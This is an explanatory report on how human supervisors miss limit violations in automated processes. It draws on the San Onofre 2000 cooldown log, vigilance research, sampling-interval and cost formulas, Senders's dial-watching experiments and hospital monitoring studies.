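# Divided attention and monitoring frequency in human oversight of automated systems

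## Watching an automated system for limit violations: terms and a case

Human oversight of an automated system usually means that a machine runs a process while a person watches for problems and steps in when necessary. This arrangement is called supervisory control. The machine might be an autopilot holding an aircraft's altitude or an AI agent editing files on a company's servers. Research on supervisory control comes mostly from nuclear and aviation engineering and from the psychology of attention. A recurring problem in this research is that the person often misses the moment when a quantity crosses a limit, even when the reading is in plain view.

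A supervisor has to look at the quantity, compare it with the limit, recognise a violation, and act. It is easy to do one of these without the next. For example, someone can write down a temperature every half hour and never work out whether it is changing too fast.

A limit violation is a state or action outside a bound set in advance, such as a maximum temperature, a maximum rate of change or a forbidden action. An excursion is one continuous period of violation. The sampling interval is the time between successive looks at the same quantity. The detection delay runs from the start of a violation to the moment when someone able to act recognises it. All four terms apply to an event at a Californian nuclear plant in October 2000, which did no lasting harm and left unusually clear records.

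### The cooldown at San Onofre

On 7 October 2000, operators at Southern California Edison's San Onofre nuclear plant shut down the Unit 2 reactor for refuelling. They finished cooling it the next day. *Errata* (Marschall, 2001), the corrected version of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspection report, gives the fullest account of what went wrong that afternoon.

In a reactor of this kind, large reactor coolant pumps circulate water that carries heat out of the core. The water leaves through a pipe called the hot leg and returns through the cold legs. The fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so a smaller circuit has to take over when the large pumps stop. The plant's safety analysis report, the NRC's *San Onofre 2&3 FSAR*, describes this circuit. The circuit's pumps draw water from the hot leg and push it through heat exchangers, or past them along a bypass line, and back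 to the cold legs. Operators control the speed of cooling with valves that divide the flow between the exchangers and the bypass. Sending more water through the exchangers makes the returning water colder.

Cooling too fast is dangerous because the reactor vessel's steel wall is thick. When the water cools quickly, the inside of the wall cools before the outside, which puts the steel under stress. A small undetected flaw could then grow, and the vessel could fail in a brittle way, without stretching first. An NRC file on the plant's technical specifications (the operating rules that go with its licence) sets out this reasoning. The aim is to prevent a leak that operators cannot shut off, or a loss-of-coolant accident.

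The limit is stricter when the water is colder. The NRC's *RCS Pressure and Temperature (P/T) Limits* (1996) allowed a fall of 100°F in any one-hour period while the cold leg was above 160°F, and set the limit by a curve below that temperature. On the afternoon in question, the limit was about 40°F in an hour. Operators also had to verify the cooldown rate every 30 minutes. Standard text from 2004 in the NRC file justifies this interval by noting that control room instruments let operators follow the temperature between checks and that, because the limit is hourly, a half-hourly check leaves time to assess and correct a small deviation.

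When the operators stopped the last running coolant pump, flow through the core dropped from about 100,000 gallons a minute to about 4,000. With less water passing the fuel, the hot-leg temperature was bound to rise, and the procedure allowed for that. It directed operators to adjust the flow to hold the cold-leg temperature steady or continue the cooldown. One operator instead felt an urgent need to lower the hot-leg temperature, so he or she opened the heat exchanger's outlet valve and closed the bypass. The cold-leg temperature fell from 128°F to 80°F in a few minutes, a 48°F drop that exceeded the allowance for a whole hour. The crew then went on with a controlled cooldown, apparently unaware that anything was wrong.

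About a month earlier, the operators had completed training on this manoeuvre, including which temperature indications to use and how to control temperature once the pump was off. But Edison's own evaluation, which Marschall cites, found the simulator deficient because it modelled very little decay heat (the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown) compared with the real plant after a long run at full power. The hot-side temperature may therefore have risen faster than it had in training. That would help explain the sense of urgency, though the inspectors did not draw the connection.

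The case differs slightly from strict supervisory control because a person set the valves, not an automatic controller. The monitoring task was the same, though, since the crew had a standing duty to check a running process against a limit.

### Four entries in a log

The operators kept a cooldown log, which lets us follow their check entry by entry. The last column below is calculated from the logged temperatures, and the operators did not have it during the check.

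| Time | Where the instrument sat | Temperature | Rate in the log | Fall since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | Cold leg, loop 2A | 137.4°F | 23°F per hour | – |
| 1:45 p.m. | Cold leg, loop 1B | 130.6°F | "N/A" | 6.8°F in 15 minutes |
| 2:20 p.m. | Outlet pipe of the shutdown cooling pumps | 83.0°F | "N/A" | 47.6°F in 35 minutes |
| 2:50 p.m. | Same outlet pipe | 79.75°F | 6.5°F per hour | 3.25°F in 30 minutes |

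At 1:30 the check worked as intended. The operators recorded a temperature and a rate, and the rate was well inside the limit. Then they stopped one of the coolant pumps and switched to a thermometer in another loop. They restarted the calculation with the new instrument. A rate needs two readings, so at 1:45 they had no rate to enter. After stopping the last pump, they switched to a thermometer at the outlet of the smaller pumps and restarted the calculation again. So at 2:20 somebody wrote down a temperature almost 48°F below the previous entry and put "N/A" beside it.

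The 2:50 entry is in some ways the worst of the four because it looks reassuring. Its rate of 6.5°F per hour is correct for the two readings from the last instrument, but they cover only the half hour after the drop. The limit applied to a full hour, and the hour ending at 2:50 probably still included the whole drop.

The operators recorded no cooldown rate for 80 minutes, from 1:30 to 2:50. Marschall writes that they switched instruments three times, but the entries show three instruments and two changes.

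The entries show the violation when they are read as a single series. Between 1:30 and 2:20 the temperature went from 137.4°F to 83.0°F, a calculated fall of 54.4°F in 50 minutes, which exceeds the hourly limit of 40°F. The comparison was rough because the readings come from different instruments at different points in the circuit, and these need not agree. It was still good enough to raise the alarm, because the disagreement would have to exceed 14°F to bring the fall back under 40°F, and the inspectors' own account also describes a large drop, from 128°F to 80°F.

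A record like this is a coarse log, one too sparse, too averaged or too often restarted to show every violation that matters. In this case the restarts hid the violation. Averaging would also have obscured it, because the mean rate over the whole 80 minutes works out to about 43°F per hour, and a single calculation across the gap would have made a gross violation look marginal.

### How the violation came to light

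Operations management, not the half-hourly check, found the violation about an hour after the rapid cooldown, when it reviewed what had happened as the last pump stopped. The operators then halted the cooldown at once, as the rules required.

The detection delay was therefore about an hour. The drop took only minutes, but the excursion lasted longer because any one-hour period that included the drop exceeded the limit. If someone had compared the 2:20 reading with the 1:45 reading, the delay would have been at most 35 minutes. The extra delay made little difference this time because the water cooled by only about another 3°F between 2:20 and 2:50, but it would have mattered more in a process that was still running away.

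Edison calculated the stresses in the vessel wall and concluded that the plant could continue to operate. The NRC found two violations, one for departing from the procedure and one for failing to verify the rate. It rated both "Green", the lowest of its four grades, meaning very low safety significance, because the vessel remained operable. According to the US Department of Energy handbook page *Exceeding Heatup and Cooldown Rates* (1993), exceeding a cooldown limit normally poses no immediate hazard and requires only an assessment of the plant's future fatigue life. Although San Onofre was not a near-disaster, the case is useful because a trained crew with a written rule and working instruments missed a large violation, and outsiders can see how from the documents.

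### What can defeat a watch

A person watching an automated system can miss a limit violation for any of four reasons: their attention is on something else, they wait too long between looks, the violation isn't visible in the record, or they rely on another check to catch it. These problems often occur together but have different remedies, so it helps to identify which ones were present in any failure.

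Record-keeping almost certainly failed at San Onofre. The inspectors traced the missed detection directly to operators switching instruments and restarting the log. The mistake was letting each change erase the history, not changing instruments in itself, since the operators' training had covered which indications to use.

The crew's record on monitoring frequency is mixed. The gaps between temperature readings were 15, 35 and 30 minutes, so only one exceeded the half-hour interval, by five minutes. But the crew went 80 minutes without comparing a reading with the limit. Anyone who judges a monitoring arrangement should ask for the interval between comparisons, because a reading that nobody compares with anything does not count as a check. Even careful half-hourly checks could not have prevented a drop that took a few minutes. They could only have shortened the time until somebody knew, which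 depends on how the sampling interval compares with the length of an excursion.

The case does not show the weakness of relying on another check, such as a colleague or a second monitor. A second monitor is an automated checker, such as an alarm system, that watches the same process as the person. Marschall describes no alarm on the cooldown rate and no colleague whom the operators were counting on to notice. NRC inspectors observed the cooldown on 7 and 8 October, and Marschall (2000), in *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*, reported no findings from that observation. But nothing indicates that the inspectors were in the control room during the 80 minutes in question, or that the crew was less careful because of them.

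Attention clearly played a part in causing the violation. The operator at the valves was intent on the hot side while the limit applied to the cold side. The NRC's classification supports this. Its *2000 Human Factors Information System Report for Plant Docket 361* (2002) lists the event twice under awareness or attention, once under training and once under procedures, though somebody assigned these labels afterwards, so they are weak evidence. Psychologists use the term "cognitive lockup" for the tendency to finish dealing with one fault before attending to another, even a more urgent one, and the valve error somewhat resembles this. Attention explains the log less well, because two entries of "N/A", 35 minutes apart, look more like a habit in filling out the form than like distraction.

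### When attention fades

The San Onofre crew was busy, but attention can also fail when a person has watched for a long time and almost nothing has happened. People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

The classic demonstration is by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory imitation of the job. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move round a blank white face in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its rare double jumps. Detection dropped steeply within the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly.

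Rarity seems to matter as well as time. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes a more recent laboratory task in which the miss rate (the share of real targets that a person fails to report) rose from 40% in the first block of trials to 76% in the last when targets were rare. When targets were frequent, it fell from 29% to about 17%. The individual percentages are unreliable because the rare condition had only two targets in each block, and the paper includes a caution about them, but the opposite directions of the two trends are harder to dismiss.

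Researchers still dispute why detection falls. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. The second change would also lower the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a person reports as violations. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of experiments on the question and add a third possible explanation, that the observer stops attending to the display altogether for part of the watch. This is hard to distinguish from the other two combined when the only data are misses and false alarms.

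The remedies matter more than the mechanism to someone drawing up a watch rota. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

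## Choosing how often to look

Even a fully alert supervisor will miss an excursion that starts and ends between two looks. The chance of this depends on the sampling interval, T, and the length of the excursion, d. First assume that a look takes no time and that anyone who looks during an excursion recognises it.

### The chance of catching an excursion

Suppose a supervisor looks every T minutes and an excursion is equally likely to start at any moment between two looks. The wait until the next look is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The supervisor catches the excursion if the wait is shorter than d, which has a probability of d/T. Once d is as long as T, at least one look must fall inside the excursion. So:

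P(catch) = min(1, d/T)

A supervisor who looks every 30 minutes has a 10/30, or 33%, chance of catching a 10-minute excursion, and would have to look every 10 minutes to be sure of catching it. If a violation lasts until someone stops it, the supervisor will always find it at the next look, so only the detection delay matters. If T is the interval between looks, that delay is T/2 on average and T at worst, or 15 and 30 minutes here.

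Many supervisors have no timetable and look when it occurs to them. If their looks come at purely random moments, averaging one every T minutes, the probability that no look falls within a period of length d is exp(−d/T). So:

P(catch) = 1 − exp(−d/T)

For the same example this gives 28%, only slightly worse than the 33% for regular looks. The difference grows with longer excursions. Regular half-hourly looks always catch a 30-minute excursion, but random looks at the same average rate catch it only 63% of the time. The average delay in finding a lasting violation also doubles, to T, and the delay has no upper bound. With random looks averaging one per half hour, it exceeds 90 minutes in about 5% of cases.

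Looking at regular intervals has its own weakness when the process is cyclical. For example, a heater might run too hot for 10 minutes of every 30-minute cycle. A supervisor who looks every 30 minutes always sees the same point in the cycle, so they see either every violation or none, and are twice as likely to see none. The supervisor could instead look once in each half hour, at a random moment. The gap between looks would then never exceed an hour, and recurring violations would be unlikely to stay hidden for long.

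A supervisor may also look during a violation and not recognise it. If they recognise it with probability p on each look, the chance of catching a short excursion falls to p × d/T. The average delay for a lasting violation rises to T × (1/p − 1/2), because the supervisor may need several looks. With half-hourly looks and p = 1/2, the average delay is 45 minutes instead of 15. This formula underestimates the delay because it treats each failure as independent, and someone who misreads a display once may well misread it the same way half an hour later.

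### The time left to act

Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to do something about it. This gives a safety condition:

T + time to recognise + time to act < time to harm

If harm follows 45 minutes after a violation starts, and the supervisor needs 5 minutes to recognise the problem and 10 to correct it, the interval between looks, T, must be under 30 minutes. The condition uses the worst-case delay, which is T, because the average is misleading. Looking every 40 minutes gives an average delay of 20 minutes, but in a quarter of cases the delay exceeds 30 minutes and the supervisor is too late to prevent the harm. Allowing for one look that misses the violation means replacing T with 2T, which brings the interval below 15 minutes.

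Sometimes the condition requires checks more frequent than any person could sustain, and a half-hourly rule like San Onofre's cannot meet it when harm takes only minutes. The designer can then move the limit further from the harmful level, so that a violation starts earlier and leaves more time before harm, but this causes more alarms over harmless cases. Otherwise a machine has to make the correction.

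### Following a signal and checking a limit

The formulas so far need a value for d. For a quantity that fluctuates continuously, engineers often start instead from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a result from communications theory. If the highest frequency in a signal's fluctuations, called its bandwidth, is W hertz (cycles per second), reconstructing the whole signal from evenly spaced readings requires at least 2W readings a second. A temperature whose fastest fluctuation takes an hour per cycle therefore needs a reading at least every 30 minutes. With fewer readings, the record can be wrong. For example, a temperature that rises and falls once every half hour looks constant to someone who reads it every half hour. An observer who can read the rate of change as well as the value needs only half as many readings.

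John Senders, who studied attention for the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, used this theorem in the 1950s and 1960s to predict how often people would look at instruments. But most supervisors don't need to reconstruct a signal. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) call the usual task "check-reading", or deciding only whether a value is above, below or within its limits.

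Reconstructing a signal and noticing when it crosses a limit can need very different numbers of looks. A signal that never comes near its limit needs hardly any, whatever its bandwidth, but one that crosses its limit may need more than the theorem's minimum. If a person reads a sine wave four times per cycle, twice the minimum rate, and the readings fall halfway between the peaks and the midpoint crossings, every reading is at 71% of the peak height, above or below the middle. The wave would exceed a limit set at 80% of the peak for a fifth of every cycle without a single reading above the limit. The peaks can be calculated from these readings, but a person comparing each reading with the limit doesn't do that calculation.

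Senders and colleagues proposed that a good observer would let each reading decide when to look again. If the last reading was far from the limit, the next look can wait, and if it was close, the next look should come soon. Their first version of this idea, which they call conditional sampling, assumes that the signal varies around zero in a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. After a reading Y, the best guess of the value some time later is ρY. Here ρ is the correlation between readings that far apart, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the wait grows. The uncertainty around this guess has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), which grows. The observer should look again when the guess plus a safety margin reaches the limit, L:

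ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

The value of n depends on how much risk the observer will accept. For a 1% chance of being over the limit at the next look, n is about 2.33.

Suppose a temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, its limit is 10 degrees above the average, and the correlation between successive readings decays exponentially with a time constant of an hour. A supervisor who reads the average temperature can wait 40 minutes before looking again. At 5 degrees above average, the wait falls to 8 minutes, and at 7.5 degrees it is under 2 minutes. These waits are slightly too long for strict safety, since the temperature could cross the limit and return before the next look, but they strongly support a logging rule that shortens the interval as a reading nears its limit.

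Conditional sampling helps only when a violation builds up gradually. A forbidden action, such as deleting a protected file, may happen without visible warning, and the supervisor must then again work from d, T and the time to harm.

### How people share out their looks

In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, while a camera filmed their eyes. The pointers moved unpredictably, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that glances per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, by 2.44 for each extra hertz. The sampling theorem predicts a rise of 2.

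The fit is surprising because the students were checking a limit rather than reconstructing a signal. Senders and colleagues later attributed it to the experiment's design. All four signals had the same power and threshold, so the dials differed only in how fast they changed. In either task, a sensible observer would therefore look at each dial at a rate proportional to its bandwidth. This would not have held if the thresholds had been unequal.

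The 1966 report describes a harder version with five high-school students and six dials, designed to keep the students fully occupied. From earlier studies, the experimenters estimated that an average look at an instrument took about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, which allows at most 2.5 looks a second. They chose bandwidths that added up to 1.20 hertz, so that looking at each dial at twice its bandwidth would take 2.4 looks a second. The students practised for ten hours before the filming.

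Equipment faults spoiled the recordings of two students. The averages for the other three were:

| Bandwidth of dial (hertz) | Looks per second that the theorem requires | Looks per second on film | Looks per second after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.494 | 0.823 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.435 | 0.596 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.425 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.284 | 0.316 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.236 | 0.246 |
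| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.215 | 0.221 |

The correction accounts for consecutive looks at the same dial, which the film showed as one look because the student's eyes stayed still. Senders and colleagues estimated how often this happened by assuming that each new look went to a dial at random, with probability proportional to the dial's bandwidth. The corrected figures give a slope of 1.34, still well short of 2. These figures depend partly on the theory being tested, so the uncorrected slope of about 0.6 is the safer description of the students' eye movements.

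The students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest one too rarely. Senders and colleagues offered several explanations. The students may have forgotten the readings of slow dials during the long gaps between looks, and so checked them again early. The signals were also sums of regular waves, which made them easier to predict than truly random ones, and their variances may not have been exactly equal.

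In one of the spoiled recordings, the signal to the fastest dial had failed, so its pointer did not move. The student looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. She spread the spare time fairly evenly over the other five dials. Looking less often is efficient if the quantity really is steady. But a broken sensor can also hold a pointer still, and someone who has stopped looking won't notice when it starts moving again. This recording covers only one person on one afternoon, but the worry applies to any reading that rarely changes.

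### What draws the eye

*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reviews three models that Senders developed to explain results like these. In the periodic model, people look at each dial at a fixed interval that depends on the dial's bandwidth. In the random constrained model, they choose the next dial at random, but are more likely to choose faster dials. In the conditional model, the next look depends on what they last saw. Senders could not properly test the conditional model against the others because he had no record of where the pointers stood at each look.

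Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, at Delft University of Technology, made that record. They asked 86 students to watch seven 90-second videos of six dials, with the same bandwidths as in the 1966 experiment, and to press the spacebar when any pointer crossed its threshold. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second. The relation between bandwidth and looking was very close to that in Senders's uncorrected data, with a slope of about 0.6.

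However, the students seem to have reacted mostly to what the pointers were doing at the time. They didn't check each dial at a fixed interval, and they were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, whether these were approaching the threshold or leaving it. They had practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial, so they can hardly have known the bandwidths in advance.

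Even so, they caught only 48% of the crossings in their first video and 51% in their last. On the slowest dial they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. These figures are rough because there was about one crossing a second, all six dials shared one key, and any press within half a second of a crossing could count as a catch, so a press meant for one dial could be credited to another. Still, the low score on the slowest dial suggests that relying on movement to attract attention is risky, because a dangerous quantity can drift over its limit slowly.

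The layout of the dials mattered too. The slope of looking against bandwidth was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, and 0.44 in the layout that needed the most eye movement. The share of crossings caught fell only from 53% to 48% between these two layouts, and the decline was not steady across the layouts in between. A designer should therefore keep the quantities that need frequent looks close together and near the centre, though the gain will probably be modest.

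The students knew that a pointer was moving fast before they looked at it. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested whether peripheral vision explained this. Thirty-three students watched shortened versions of the same videos, once with the whole display visible and once through a circular window, slightly larger than one dial, that followed their gaze and hid everything else.

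Without peripheral vision, the slope of glances against bandwidth fell from 0.47 to 0.095. Faster pointers no longer attracted more glances, and the share of crossings the students caught fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. They may have caught fewer partly because they were more cautious, since they also pressed the key less often and made half as many false presses.

The results favour salience (how strongly something stands out at that moment) over learned expectations about which dials are fast, but they don't rule expectation out. When attention was measured by time spent on each dial instead of the number of glances, about two fifths of its relation with bandwidth remained with the window. The students also directed their attention better by the end of each one-minute video than at the start, with or without the window. The layout changed from one video to the next, so they had little chance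 to learn it. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter suggest repeating the experiment with many hours of practice on a single layout. Until then, the finding applies more securely to newcomers than to operators with years at the same panel.

They therefore advise making the most important events the most noticeable. For a dangerous quantity that changes slowly, a marker could start moving or flashing as the reading nears its limit. The window condition also resembles a common software setup in which a supervisor can open only one log or screen at a time. The supervisor can't notice changes on the hidden screens, and so needs either a timetable for checking them or a single overview that shows movement in all of them.

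### What a look is worth

Looking all the time would avoid most of these problems, but each look takes time and attention. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how long a supervisor should wait between readings to get the best overall result, given that he or she resets the controls after each one. His method calculates the value of a reading before anyone takes it. The supervisor considers each possible reading, finds the best control setting for it, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each reading is. A new reading is worth taking if this average beats the best result possible without it by enough to justify the time and attention that looking takes.

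A simpler calculation captures the same trade-off for limit violations. Let c be the loss from each look, which might be the time it takes to read a panel or an AI agent's log. Violations start at an average rate of λ per minute, and each causes a loss of k for every minute it goes undetected. Assume that violations are rare and that each lasts until a look finds it.

Looking every T minutes costs c/T per minute. Each violation goes undetected for T/2 minutes on average, so undetected violations cost λkT/2 per minute. The total is:

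cost per minute = c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λk/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

T* = √(2c/(λk))

If c = 1, k = 10 and violations occur on average once per 6,000 minutes (100 hours), then T* = √(2 × 6,000/10) = √1,200, or about 35 minutes. At that interval, looks and undetected violations each add about 0.029 per minute to the expected loss.

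The total cost changes little near the best interval. Looking every 20 minutes or every 60 minutes raises it by only about 15% in this example, and an interval twice or half the best one raises it by 25%. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, so a violation rate that is wrong by a factor of four makes T* wrong by a factor of two. The formula can justify long intervals for a very reliable system, which is why researchers dispute whether people who seldom check such a system are careless or sensible.

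The answer changes if excursions end on their own. If every excursion lasts d minutes, a look is useful only for cutting it short, and the same cost figures show that looking is worthwhile only if d is longer than T*. In the example, no schedule of looks is worthwhile against 10-minute excursions, because most looks find nothing and the few that find something save only a few minutes. Such excursions need a continuous record or an automatic monitor. This assumes that discovering an excursion has no other benefit. Looking may still be worthwhile if finding one leads somebody to repair the cause.

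People don't always choose the best interval between looks. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked participants to predict a randomly varying signal, with a penalty for each sample and each error. One consistent departure from the best strategy was a reluctance to choose long intervals. Senders's students looked too often at slow dials, which may reflect the same tendency, although forgetting would explain it equally well. An operator's own sense of how often to look is therefore a poor guide. It can lead the operator to check slow quantities too often or to stop checking a motionless dial altogether.

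### Where the cost model fails

The formula treats violations as independent events, but faults often come in clusters. A worn valve that sticks once will probably stick again. If the violation rate is ten times higher for the day after one is found, T* in the example drops from 35 minutes to 11. A fixed interval would be too long during a cluster and too short the rest of the time, so the rule should shorten the interval after any violation and lengthen it again only after a period without violations.

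The violation rate is also hard to know, especially for a new system. Suppose a supervisor who would have caught every violation has seen none in 6,000 minutes. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 6,000 minutes, the usual 95% upper bound when the count is zero. Using that bound gives an interval of 20 minutes. Infrequent looks make the rate harder to estimate because they miss violations. Half-hourly looks catch only a third of violations that last 10 minutes, so the supervisor has to triple the number found to estimate the number that occurred. A supervisor who doesn't make this correction will conclude that the system is reliable and look even less often. It is safer to begin with a short interval and lengthen it as evidence accumulates.

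The model fails most seriously when the harm is catastrophic. It assigns the same cost to every undetected minute, but a reactor vessel or a deleted database may suffer no permanent harm for 30 minutes and then be lost. An average cost hides that jump, and there may be no convincing value of k for an outcome that nobody will accept. The safety condition should then override the cost calculation. If harm comes after 30 minutes, and recognising and correcting the violation takes 10, the interval between checks must be under 20 minutes, even though the formula gives 35.

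## Choosing what to record

A supervisor who works from a log sees only what was recorded. The log can fail to show a violation even when every entry is correct, because each entry covers one moment, one average or one stretch of clock time, and the limit may apply to something else. This happened at San Onofre when operators restarted the series, but it can happen in other ways.

### How correct entries hide a violation

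The simplest record is a snapshot of the current value, but it misses short excursions between readings, just as a supervisor's periodic checks do. Using an instrument that keeps the highest and lowest values since the last reading, as a maximum–minimum thermometer does, is easier than taking readings more often. A supervisor who visits every four hours will then learn that the value went outside its limits, though possibly four hours late.

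Averaging hides excursions even when the instrument reads continuously. Suppose the limit is 100, and a quantity spends five minutes of an hour at 112 and the other 55 minutes at 98. The hourly mean is:

(5 × 112 + 55 × 98)/60 = 99.2

The log therefore shows an hour within the limit. A five-minute peak would have to exceed 122 to push the mean over 100. Storing the maximum and minimum with the mean would reveal the peak of 112. A single faulty reading can also produce a high maximum, so it helps to store the number of minutes over the limit.

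Two records can agree closely and both miss the extremes. *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations* compared 1,025 heart rates that nurses had written down with hourly statistics from the patients' monitors. The hourly mean was within one beat per minute of the nurses' figures on average, but the hourly maximum was about 15 beats higher and the minimum about 10 lower.

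Logs can also miss a breach of a rate-of-change limit when the change spans two log periods. Suppose a temperature may fall by at most 40°F in any hour, and operators log the fall for each clock hour. If the temperature falls 30°F in the last 20 minutes of one hour and 25°F in the first 20 minutes of the next, and is otherwise steady, both entries are acceptable even though it fell 55°F in 40 minutes. Even under steady supervision, the temperature could fall almost 80°F within an hour, nearly twice the limit, without an unacceptable entry.

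The remedy is a rolling window, which compares each reading with the highest reading of the past 60 minutes. With a reading every 10 minutes and a starting temperature of 140°F, the two methods give:

| Time | Temperature | Fall so far in this clock hour | Fall from the highest reading in the past 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:40 | 140°F | 0°F | 0°F |
| 1:50 | 125°F | 15°F | 15°F |
| 2:00 | 110°F | 30°F | 30°F |
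| 2:10 | 97.5°F | 12.5°F | 42.5°F |
| 2:20 | 85°F | 25°F | 55°F |

The rolling figure exceeds the limit at 2:10, but the clock-hour figure never does. Comparing each reading only with the one an hour earlier is less reliable, because the temperature may have risen in between, and the comparison would then understate the fall.

A rolling window needs an unbroken series of readings, so changing instruments shouldn't restart it. The operators can read both instruments when they switch and note the difference. If the old one reads 130°F and the new one 126°F, they add 4°F to the new readings until the window contains no old ones. This works only while the difference stays the same, and stopping a pump may well change it. If they can't read both instruments together, they should still subtract one reading from the other and treat a result near the limit as a possible violation.

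An "N/A" entry should count as a missed check. The time since the last valid comparison then keeps increasing, and somebody has to respond when it exceeds the permitted interval. Under that rule, the San Onofre check would have been overdue from 2:00, half an hour after the last calculated rate.

Software can also discard evidence that a quantity has crossed a limit. Some industrial databases save space by storing a reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, called a deadband. If the deadband is 2 and the last stored value is 99, a quantity can exceed a limit of 100 and stay at 100.9 indefinitely without a new entry.

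A deadband can also make a fast change look slow. Suppose a system takes a reading every 10 minutes, and a temperature holds steady for two hours and then drops 50°F before the next reading. The log has one entry at the start and another 130 minutes later. Anyone who joins them with a straight line sees a fall of about 23°F per hour. To prevent this, the software should also store the last reading before any large change. It should store every crossing of a limit, however small the change. It should also make an entry at some maximum interval even if nothing has changed, so that people can tell a steady quantity from a failed sensor.

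### Losses measured in hospitals

Hospitals offer unusually good measurements of what intermittent records leave out. Researchers can attach a continuous monitor to a patient, hide its readings from the staff to avoid affecting the patient's care, and compare the readings with the nurses' usual records.

In *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent*, Sun, Sessler and colleagues (2015) recorded patients' oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, every minute for up to 48 hours after surgery. Nurses typically took readings every 4 to 6 hours. Of the 594 patients with nurses' records available, 237 had a saturation below 90% for at least an hour, according to the monitor. The nurses' records for 214 of those 237, or nine in ten, contained no value below 90%.

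That share is calculated per patient, and a patient counted as detected if the nurse recorded one low value at any time, so the share of episodes missed may be even higher. However, Sun and colleagues smoothed each patient's readings over several hours before measuring durations, so saturation may have briefly risen above 90% during an "hour-long" episode.

The long interval between readings explains only some of the missed episodes. The nurses took a median of 5.6 readings a day, or about one every 4.3 hours. Evenly spaced readings at that interval would catch 23% of one-hour episodes and all six-hour ones. Yet 68 patients had an episode of more than six hours with no low value in the nurses' record. Nurses could have missed some of these episodes because they took a reading during a brief rise.

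The most extreme patient spent 2,026 minutes below 90%, an average of 36 minutes in every hour, yet the lowest of the 12 values in the nurses' record was 92%. If the nurses had taken those readings at random, independent moments, the probability of missing every low period would be 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000. The real probability was higher, because low periods come in clusters and Sun and colleagues picked this patient as an extreme case. Even so, chance alone is a poor explanation, and something about the nurses' visits probably helped keep low values out of the record.

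Sun and colleagues suspect that the act of measuring patients' oxygen changed the readings. Staff woke patients to measure their vital signs, and a patient who breathes poorly when asleep may have nearly normal oxygen for a while after waking. Nurses also sometimes encourage a patient with a low reading to breathe deeply, then record the improved value. Such values are misleading about the surrounding hours, even though they are accurate when recorded.

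Tomlinson, Pimentel and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings*, found no sign that nurses change patients' oxygen saturation by waking them. They compared 3,896 saturation readings recorded by nurses in Oxford with monitor readings from the same times. Around a saturation of 91%, the nurses' figures were about 0.9 percentage points too high, which is within the error of most oximeters, and saturation hardly changed between the minutes before a nurse's visit and the visit itself. But these patients were already on bedside monitors, and the nurses probably copied the figure from the screen. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the entries were accurate than that waking an unmonitored patient has no effect.

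Some manual entries deserve suspicion. In *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*, 22.7% of the breathing rates staff recorded were exactly 20 breaths a minute and only 3.4% were 21. A rate of 21 adds two points to the patient's warning score and can require the nurse to call for help. Staff may have estimated the rate, or counted for 15 seconds and multiplied by four, which cannot give 21. Anyone who inherits a log should check whether values cluster just inside a limit.

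### Blood pressure on the ward and under anaesthesia

Comparisons of blood pressure records show how much the losses depend on the interval and the violation. In *Incidence, Severity, and Detection of Blood Pressure Perturbations after Abdominal Surgery*, Turan, Chang and colleagues (2019) followed 312 ward patients with a hidden monitor that took a reading every minute. In *The Effect of Intermittent versus Continuous Non-Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring*, Wijnberge, van der Ster and colleagues (2022) studied 268 patients during surgery. Anaesthetists took arm-cuff readings, usually every 2 to 5 minutes, while a hidden finger cuff measured continuously. Both studies used mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

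| Study | Usual interval between readings | Violation | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4–6 hours | Oxygen saturation below 90% for at least an hour | 90% of affected patients |
| Turan and colleagues | 4–6 hours | Pressure below 65 mmHg for at least 15 minutes | 47% of affected patients |
| Turan and colleagues | 4–6 hours | Pressure above 130 mmHg for at least 30 minutes | 96% of cases |
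| Wijnberge and colleagues | 2–5 minutes | Pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute | 8% of events |

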